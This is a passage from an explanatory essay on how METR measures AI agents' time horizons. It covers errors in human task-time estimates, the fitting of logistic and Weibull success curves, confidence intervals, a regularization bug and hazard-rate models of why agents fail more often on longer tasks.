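More attempts reduce the error slowly, because METR needs four times as many successes to halve the spread on the logarithmic scale. Only successful attempts count, and these are expensive to collect on tasks that most people fail. More attempts also can't remove an error that affects all of them in the same direction, such as one caused by a pay scheme that drives slow workers away.

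### The longest tasks

Human times are most often estimated rather than measured for the longest tasks, where measurements would be most useful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have lengths from human baselines, out of 162 in the suite. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It normally stops paying baseliners after eight hours, so it is unlikely to record a success on a task that takes 20 hours.

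Estimates of human time can be badly wrong. METR's data list the easy version of the HCAST contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If harder versions take people longer, at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

To test whether such errors affected the original trend, the contributor removed all the tasks with estimated times and repeated the analysis. The result barely changed. This may be because METR's estimates were good on average, or because most of these tasks were so hard that no model completed them. A model with a one-hour horizon will probably fail a task whether it takes 10 hours or 18, so the exact rating hardly affects the fitted curve. The rating matters more once models start to complete the long tasks, as the strongest ones now do.

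The estimates could also distort the measured speed of progress. In the comments on the essay, the contributor suggested that baselined tasks tend to be short and rated too low, while estimated tasks tend to be long and may be rated too high. Suppose a model's horizon grows from a true one hour to a true eight hours, which is three doublings. If the one-hour tasks are rated at 45 minutes and the eight-hour tasks at 16 hours, the horizon will appear to have doubled more than four times.

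METR reports a similar concern from its researcher Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. METR is less worried about the long-run trend because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Over that range, even an error that grows with task length shouldn't change the overall doubling time much.

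Random error alone can make the longest ratings too high. A task can have a high rating because it really is long, because someone overestimated it, or both. The tasks with the highest ratings will therefore include more overestimates than underestimates, even if the estimates are right on average. METR concludes that most of its longest tasks probably take less time than their ratings indicate.

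Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, expected the ratings of long tasks to be too low because, on baselined tasks, leaving out failures removes the slowest people. Baselined tasks of a few hours may be rated too low while the longest estimated tasks are rated too high. METR would need more baselines of long tasks to know which effect is larger.

### What the errors do to a time horizon

Overestimated task times can inflate a strong model's time horizon. If a model completes a task that is rated at 20 hours but really takes 6, METR counts it as a 20-hour success. Errors in both directions largely cancel for models with horizons in the middle of the suite's range, but for models near the top, the suite has few longer tasks on which failures could bring the estimate back down.

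METR first checked how much overestimated task times could affect its results by lowering every rating above eight hours to eight. This reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so gross overestimates of a few very long tasks can't be the main reason for their high results. However, this check can't detect overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task rated at six hours.

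METR then used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It couldn't remove the error from the ratings without knowing the true task lengths, so it added more error and measured how the time horizon changed. If more error consistently makes the horizon longer, following that trend backwards gives an estimate of the horizon with no error.

METR took the spread of the existing errors from its earlier analysis, with less error for tasks that had more successful baselines and more for tasks that had only an estimate. It multiplied the ratings by random factors to create 200 altered datasets for each level of added error and calculated the time horizon for each one. It treated the SWAA times as exact. It then fitted this curve to the results:

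horizon with added error = observed horizon × exp(*b*λ)

Here λ is the amount of added error, measured as a variance, and *b* is the horizon's fitted growth rate. The ratings are unaltered at λ = 0 and contain about twice as much error at λ = 1. λ = −1 represents removing the original error.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an observed 50% time horizon of just under 12 hours. The fitted curve implies that doubling the error would raise this horizon by about 57%. Extrapolating the curve to λ = −1, which represents zero error, gives a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes, 36% below the observed one. The same extrapolation raised the model's 80% time horizon, the human completion time at which METR predicts it will succeed four times out of five, by 9% to 1 hour and 16 minutes. The 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 did not change substantially.

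The correction is very uncertain. METR can only simulate ratings with more error, so its figure for error-free ratings is extrapolated beyond the data. The simulations also varied widely. When METR added about as much error as the ratings already contain, the results ranged from no change in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to a 150% increase. METR says it can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction in the strongest models' 50% horizons.

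METR repeated the calculation with three other ways of fitting Claude Opus 4.6's success rates. The corrected horizons all fell between about 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes, and agreed more closely than the uncorrected ones. But all four calculations make the same assumptions about the size and form of the errors, so they would all be wrong if those assumptions were.

METR calculates its published error margins as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also found that including the uncertainty in these times made the confidence intervals for the time horizons 14% wider. But if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, a little over one doubling, and the rate of growth would stay the same.

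METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for with the available data. If so, the harder tasks would have shorter ratings than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them. This would compress the long end of the scale, which could change the doubling time as well as the individual horizons.

### Whose time counts

Even a perfectly measured human time depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues think METR's baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make its task times shorter than an average engineer's. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. Other benchmarks base their times on different people, so times from different datasets may not be comparable. The estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software, assume an engineer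 who has spent a few hours with the code, while some cybersecurity times come from the fastest team in a competition.

Familiarity with the work can matter even more than skill. METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert who already knows the work would take. Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, and those times give an idea of the gap. The six repair tasks came from five real problems in one code repository, because one problem contained two separate pieces of work.

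The repository's regular maintainers fixed the problems as part of their work. Kwa and colleagues then gave some of the problems to outside contractors from the baseliner pool, and all of them to agents running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Maintainers scored the contractors' and agents' repairs as they would score a colleague's. A repair got 1 if they could accept it as is, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The agents' scores below are averages over several runs.

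| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

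The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The gap was smallest for Issue 8, but the contractor's repair scored only 0.25, so a finished repair would have taken longer.

The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On METR's main tasks, the three models had 50% time horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes, so all three should usually have succeeded on the five-minute repairs if the maintainers' times were right. But they nearly always failed Issue 11, and GPT-4o also failed every run of the second part of Issue 9. Such failures would be unsurprising on tasks of 69 to 93 minutes.

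The agents' results still fit the contractors' times only loosely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on all five runs of a repair that took a contractor more than twice the model's time horizon, and o1 also did better on two of the repairs than the contractors' times would suggest. There are only four contractor times, and one is from a slightly different version of the task. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the agents' results are reasonably consistent with the contractors' times.

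Issue 11 is the clearest case of a task that is short for an insider and hard for an agent. It required simple comments in ten Python files. The maintainers considered it the simplest of the repairs and finished it in less than five minutes, but the models never completed it in about 30 runs. A contractor took an hour and a half and still left some trivial flaws.

The contractors and the agents seem to have struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the repository's tools and methods and had to look them up, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a working codebase. A contractor's time may therefore predict an agent's success partly because both lack some of the maintainers' knowledge, though different parts of it.

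The gap of 5 to 18 times probably doesn't apply to HCAST, because METR designed those tasks to need little context, whereas the repairs came from ordinary work on a project the maintainers knew well. People who want to know whether an agent can handle a task from their own project should therefore ask how long a competent newcomer would need, even if they could do it themselves in five minutes.

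## Turning human time into a probability of success

Suppose a task would take a newcomer 15 minutes, and an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours. The agent will probably finish the task, but someone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know how likely that is. METR estimates this probability using a curve with two adjustable numbers per agent, which it fits to the agent's results on the timed tasks.

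### The logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues predict success with this formula:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes the task in a single run, and *t* is the task's human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, in the same units as *t*. The slope, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural logarithms, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

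σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

METR takes *t* from the baselines and estimates only *h* and β. When a task's human time *t* equals the agent's horizon *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted probability of success is σ(0), or one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

The table applies the formula to an agent with a 120-minute horizon and a slope of 0.86. The 56-minute row could represent the munge_data task.

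| Human completion time (*t*) | *h*/*t* | log(*h*/*t*) | β × log(*h*/*t*) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 4.79 | 4.12 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 2.08 | 1.79 | 86% |
| 56 minutes | 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.19 | 23% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff at the agent's two-hour horizon. This agent should fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks and still complete almost one in four 8-hour tasks.

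For a given slope, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*. An agent with an eight-hour horizon and the same slope would have an 86% chance on a one-hour task, because the horizon is again eight times the task's length. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>. With a slope of 0.86, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

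The same curve gives the time horizon for any other success rate:

time horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

For an 80% chance of success, the bracket equals 1/4, which is about 0.2 when raised to the power 1/0.86. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

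METR doesn't use the same units for the slope in all its posts. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, measured per doubling of task length, which corresponds to using base-2 logarithms in the formula. Dividing by the natural log of 2 (0.693) converts it to about 0.87 in natural logarithms. Putting 0.6 straight into the formula above would give an 80% horizon of 12 minutes instead of 24.

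The slope also measures how well human time predicts success. At a slope of zero, the agent would do equally well on tasks of every length and would have no meaningful horizon. METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25 per doubling. At such slopes, doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

### Fitting the curve

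The fit starts from the agent's success rate on each task, for example 0.75 if METR scored six of the agent's eight runs as passes.

METR then gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, compared with 1 for a family with a single task. This is a compromise between weighting every family equally and weighting every task equally, which would make the larger family count 16 times as much. METR finds that leaving the weights out changes the horizons by less than 10%.

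Next METR searches for the values of *h* and β that make the agent's results most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. In practice it maximizes this sum over all tasks:

Σ *w* (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

Here *w* is the task's weight, *S* is the agent's observed success rate on it, and *p* is the probability from the curve. Each task's contribution is largest when *p* equals *S*. Running a task more times makes *S* more precise but doesn't increase the task's weight. METR fits a separate curve for each agent.

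The curve gives every task of the same length the same probability of success. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen tested this on 26 models. If the fitted curves were right and the runs independent, an agent's attempts at a task should have all passed or all failed in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. A prediction of 50% therefore often reflects uncertainty about whether the agent can do the task more than luck in a particular run.

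How much retries help depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. If the agent has a 50% chance on every task, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. But if it always completes a third of the tasks, never completes another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest, three attempts would produce a success on only about 62% of all the tasks. METR reports roughly this split for GPT-5 near its horizon.

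Many benchmarks publish only a model's total score, which isn't enough to estimate both *h* and β. In its comparison of domains, METR assumes a slope of 0.6 per doubling and finds the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut and the full method gave horizons that differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. The error can be much larger when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length, because the result depends heavily on the assumed slope.

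### Confidence intervals

An agent's horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. To estimate how much, METR uses a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data instead of building new suites. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family the same way, then runs within each task. Then it recalculates the weights and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the 95% confidence interval.

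The intervals are wide. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In its note on the limits of the time horizon, METR says it has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For earlier models, whose horizons were well inside the suite's range, the interval usually extended about a factor of two in each direction.

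METR can compare two models somewhat more precisely than it can measure either one. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, METR will overestimate both models' horizons, and part of the error will cancel when it compares them. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

These intervals reflect the limited number of tasks and runs, but not the uncertainty in the human times or the shape of the curve. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the statistical estimate.

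### The comparison with item response theory

METR adapted its curve from item response theory, the exam designers' method. In the standard two-parameter model, the probability that an agent passes a task is:

*p* = σ(β<sub>task</sub>(η − α))

The agent's ability is η and the task's difficulty is α. Each task also has its own slope, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. The statistician estimates all these numbers from the pattern of passes and failures.

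Kwa and colleagues set each task's α to the logarithm of its human completion time instead of estimating it, so the agent's ability becomes log *h*. They also give each agent, rather than each task, a slope. With 16 agents and 170 tasks, this leaves 32 parameters to estimate, compared with more than 350 in the standard model.

In exchange, Kwa and colleagues give up item response theory's tools for finding the most informative questions. Those tools could help them measure a model with fewer tasks.

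Some versions of item response theory add a parameter for lucky guesses. METR's original curve has none, although a few of the SWAA questions are multiple choice and an agent could get them right a quarter of the time by guessing. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Unlike METR, which starts with human time, *BRIDGE* (2026) first estimates each task's difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks, using the two-parameter model, and then compares difficulty with human time. On METR's tasks, a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

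*BRIDGE* then uses this line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. This helps put an old benchmark on a time scale, but models must attempt the tasks first. Because the estimates are derived from those models' results, they aren't independent evidence that human time predicts the results.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the curve gives an agent a 90% chance of success and the agent fails, the failure lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3, before weighting. If the curve gives it a 99.9% chance, the same failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9.

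For models with long horizons, the formula predicts too few failures on the shortest tasks. If an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, the formula predicts about one failure in 5,000 attempts at a two-second question. Real models fail very easy tasks occasionally, but more often than that. A flatter curve predicts more failures, about one in 400 attempts with a slope of 0.6.

The curve has only one slope, so flattening it to fit easy tasks also changes the predictions for hard ones. A flatter curve shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. For a weaker model, results on tasks longer than its 50% horizon would limit how much that horizon lengthens, but the strongest models have few such results because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours.

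In March 2026 METR tested this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results to show it passing every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. METR found no comparable drop in the 50% horizon for other models, probably because their horizons were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks.

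The published 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about ten times its 80% horizon. After the edit, the ratio was between four and five, within the range that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. This suggests that part of the published 50% figure comes from the failures on easy tasks rather than from unusual strength on 12-hour tasks.

METR notes that if a model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time, its estimated 80% horizon can fall, because the improvement flattens the curve. The 80% horizon depends on the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, so it is affected by results from tasks much longer and much shorter than itself and is not a separate measurement of reliability.

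### The regularization error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software flattened the curves further by including a penalty proportional to β² in the fit, which pulled every slope towards zero. This statistical technique, called regularization, is commonly used to keep fitted numbers from becoming too large, but METR had no good reason to use it here.

A flatter curve tends to push the 50% point away from the middle of the suite's range. The penalty therefore made weak models' 50% horizons too short and strong models' too long, with less effect on those in between. It also generally made the 80% horizons too short, especially for earlier models. Correcting the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

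METR kept the penalty term in its code for convenience but made it 10,000 times weaker, so it has no practical effect. Horizons published before the correction, including those in the January 2026 announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, still contain the error and aren't directly comparable with later figures.

### Other curves and a test on unseen families

Because of this error, METR tried 11 alternatives to its standard fit. One gives all models the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carries some risk of failure, as it does for people. METR also tried curves that approach 100% more slowly, a Weibull curve from survival analysis, and fits that minimize squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes less. The simplest method averages an agent's success rate over tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

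The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The table gives the horizons from four of the methods. METR published the first 50% horizon, and the other values are derived from METR's noise-corrected horizons and the percentage changes it reported with them.

| Method | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
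| Logistic curve, separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | about 70 minutes |
| Same, with success limited to 99.5% | about 11.2 hours | about 77 minutes |
| Weibull curve | about 11.2 hours | about 68 minutes |
| Logistic curve, one slope for all models | about 8.3 hours | about 96 minutes |

To see which method predicts best, METR removed one task family from a model's results, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the missing family. It repeated this for every family and every model. Removing one task at a time would have been a weaker test, since a model's result on a 3-by-3 crossword could help predict its result on a 5-by-5 one.

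The single shared slope predicted the missing results best, on both squared error and likelihood. According to METR, one model's results contain too little information to estimate its slope well, so a separate slope adds more noise than accuracy. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were the same.

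Several other methods, including the Weibull curve and METR's standard fit, did almost as well as the shared slope. The test is also least informative about long tasks, where the methods disagree most. The missing families come from the same suite, so they include few tasks long enough to show whether a strong model's success falls to 50% at 8 hours or at 12. The shared slope is a good default for predicting results on tasks like METR's, but its lead doesn't establish how long Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is.

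METR finds that most reasonable alternatives leave recent models' horizons within the published confidence intervals, though they tend to lower the 50% horizons and raise the 80% horizons.

### A bend between 2 and 30 minutes

All the logistic fits assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step for an agent as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian and Nguyen instead fitted a single curve for all 26 models that could rise at different rates but never fall. It was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

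On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spend a large share of their time on the instructions, which may contribute to the flat stretch.

Fithian and Nguyen also built a more detailed model, in which a task's difficulty depends on its human time, its family, and a random amount specific to the task. To get the success rate at a given human time, they average over the whole spread of difficulties, so the prediction applies to a randomly chosen task of that length, not just one of average difficulty.

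They compared the methods by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. A shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of them, which supports METR's own finding. Both new models beat the shared slope on all 12.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now several years behind the strongest ones. For some of these, the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The straight line fits fairly well around the strongest models' horizons, so the bend is a smaller problem for them.

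In its note on the limits of the time horizon, METR had recommended a flexible curve to anyone with a large enough benchmark, but said its own suite had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters per model. It also wanted a method that readers could easily understand, and reproducing its analysis already required about 300,000 logistic fits. When METR tried flexible curves in March 2026, it fitted a separate one to each model, and they predicted no better. Fithian and Nguyen think their version did better because all the models share one curve, which is therefore fitted to far more data.

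Their second model gives each AI an ability score that isn't expressed in minutes. They found that these scores, once rescaled, were almost identical to the logarithms of the horizons from the shared-slope fit. Their own improved horizons were not as close. They suggest that METR's graph may measure general ability at software tasks more accurately than it measures time. If so, the order of the models and the distances between them are more trustworthy than the minutes given for the weaker models.

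### What happens without the public tasks

A model may have seen public tasks during training, so METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. This removed all 5 RE-Bench tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and 1 of the 66 SWAA questions.

For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, where the model had done far better than its predecessor on four tasks:

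| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5, success rate | Claude Opus 4.6, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small language model into a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best training settings from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Training on the public tasks could explain such a jump, but Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the material. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, require improving a measured result as far as possible. METR suspects that the successes are real and that the drop mostly reflects how few long tasks METR has.

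Even on that reading, a few tasks rated at eight hours added nearly five hours to the model's horizon. Someone predicting its success on a different kind of eight-hour task, such as finding a bug in an unfamiliar program, has good reason to use the lower figure. METR estimates that correcting for noise in the human times would reduce that figure further, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

### Why METR reports no 99% time horizon

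Some work is worth handing to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are harmful or hard to detect. The formula gives a 99% time horizon for any agent. For the agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, it is 34 seconds. This figure depends heavily on the slope, and would be 73 seconds with a slope of 1 but only 3 seconds with a slope of 0.6.

Measuring 99% reliability would require many tasks on which the agent succeeds about 99% of the time. METR estimates that it would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than there are in all of Time Horizon 1.1. That number is plausible because an agent that fails 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so even a perfect record would only just be convincing evidence of 99% reliability. The tasks would need to be varied because similar ones could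 miss the kind of problem that would make the agent fail in actual use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of a missing file or a broken scoring program, no agent could succeed more than 98% of the time, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to a few broken tasks. The tasks would have to be very short too, which makes them harder to design and to time accurately.

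METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. That similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, since METR reads both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. If models kept failing a small share of easy tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to task length, the 50% horizon could keep growing while the 99% horizon barely grew.

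### Whether the curve creates the trend

*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that METR's exponential trend is almost an artifact of its method. It claims that, under a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task than the last is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. METR also mainly tests models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to make their models better at this kind of task.

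A METR employee, speaking personally, has said that the exponential trend appears because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' success rates on them have risen at a roughly steady pace, not because of the logistic curve. On this account, each equal gain in the overall score multiplies the task length by roughly the same factor.

The design of the suite does matter, since METR chose how to spread the task lengths. But the method doesn't force scores to rise. If models had stopped improving, their horizons would have stopped growing. Fithian and Nguyen criticize the curve in detail but don't dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that the fit doesn't use release dates. The choice of curve also matters far less over the whole period than for a single model. It changes the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of 1.5, while horizons have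 grown from 2 seconds to many hours.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of models on a public collection of mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form with no causal interpretation. The study also fitted a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size, so a good fit by either one is little evidence about why models fail more often on longer tasks.

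## Why agents fail more often on longer tasks, and what human time leaves out

The logistic curve describes how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. One simple explanation is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a formula in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He has since changed his mind about part of it, and researchers still disagree about how much they can infer from the shape of the curve.

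### A constant risk per minute

Ord borrowed the term "hazard" from survival analysis. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. Minutes here measure how long a person would need for the work, not how long the agent runs.

In Ord's original model, the hazard is the same in every minute. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task. A four-hour task then amounts to two such stretches in a row, so the chance is 25%, and for a six-hour task it is 12.5%. Success halves with every additional 50% time horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

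*p* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

The symbols mean the same as in the logistic formula, but there is no slope to estimate, so the horizon alone determines the chance of success at every length. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

80% time horizon = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 *h*

If an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each of three stretches of a task, its chance of getting through all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%, so the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon.

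A constant hazard would arise if tasks consisted of many small steps of similar difficulty, and one failed step ruined the whole task. A 60-minute task then carries the same risk whether it is treated as one piece or as six 10-minute pieces. The constant-hazard model could also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, because if a new AI model halves the hazard throughout, its horizon doubles at every success rate.

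Ord compared his prediction with results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The second is about a quarter of the first, rather than the third he predicted, but he considered the difference within the margin of error. He also drew his curve over METR's graphs for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, despite having one fewer parameter, though he didn't test this formally.

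However, a constant hazard would produce only a 3.1-fold gap, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap across all the models they tested. Agents' success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than Ord's formula predicts.

METR's human baseliners depart much further from a constant hazard rate. Their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 0.4% chance of completing a 12-hour task. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is correct for a 6-hour task.) On METR's graph, their success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

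### A risk that changes during the task

The Weibull curve adds one parameter to Ord's formula:

*p* = 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

The shape, *k*, determines how the hazard changes as the work goes on. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1, rises when *k* is above 1, and falls when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.7, the hazard drops by about a fifth each time the agent gets twice as far into the task.

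The 80% time horizon is now 0.32<sup>1/*k*</sup> × *h*, where *h* is the 50% horizon. It is a fifth of *h* when *k* is ln 0.32 / ln 0.2, or about 0.7. It is a quarter of *h* when *k* is about 0.8, and a sixth when *k* is about 0.6.

The table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| Human completion time | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Logistic, slope 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
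| 1 minute | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| 56 minutes | 72% | 67% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are almost the same for tasks of up to two hours. They differ for 16-hour tasks, but an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds too rarely at that length for a small suite to show which curve is right.

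Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and got a shape below 1 for every model, which means the hazard, or rate of failure, falls during a task. The leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human baseliners had a shape of about 0.37, so their hazard fell faster. Larger models had a lower hazard throughout, but he found no sign that it fell faster than in smaller models. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas agents keep making random errors.

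In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because of this analysis. The fact that every model's shape parameter was below 1 impressed him more than the better fit, which an extra parameter guarantees. He didn't conclude that the Weibull curve was correct. Hamilton's comparison had favoured it for seven language models and the logistic curve for seven others. The choice of curve matters when high reliability is needed, because the 99% horizon can be a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic.

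### Safer later, or easier tasks?

Hamilton and Ord read the low shape values as evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. This is plausible, because an agent that has understood the instructions and got the software running may have passed the riskiest part.

But the same curve can appear even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks (the hard ones) and 8 hours on the other half. On average, it completes 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would complete only 45% of 45%, or 20%, of the four-hour tasks. The drop is smaller because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at two hours, and its success on the easy ones falls slowly. A single curve drawn through these averages would therefore have a falling hazard.

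Ord raised this possibility in 2025 to explain the human curve, which combines people of different ability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks on which the hazard rises. A Weibull shape below 1 is equally ambiguous, so Hamilton's result can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, however precisely he measures the curve.

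Human time may predict success for a reason other than the number of steps in a task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as its strength, like a chess player's rating. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* then has a probability *h*/(*h* + *t*) of completing a task of length *t*. This is the logistic curve with a slope of 1, and it makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to what Ord found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under this model, an eight-hour task would be hard because of its high rating, whether or not it gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

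Tasks of similar length differ greatly in how difficult they are for an agent. In METR's results for tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each task, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two-thirds. The differences in length within this range are too small to explain that gap. Variation among tasks of similar length must therefore account for much of the gradual decline in success rate as tasks get longer.

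Even if tasks differ greatly, the hazard within each task could still fall as the agent works through it.

### What repeated runs add

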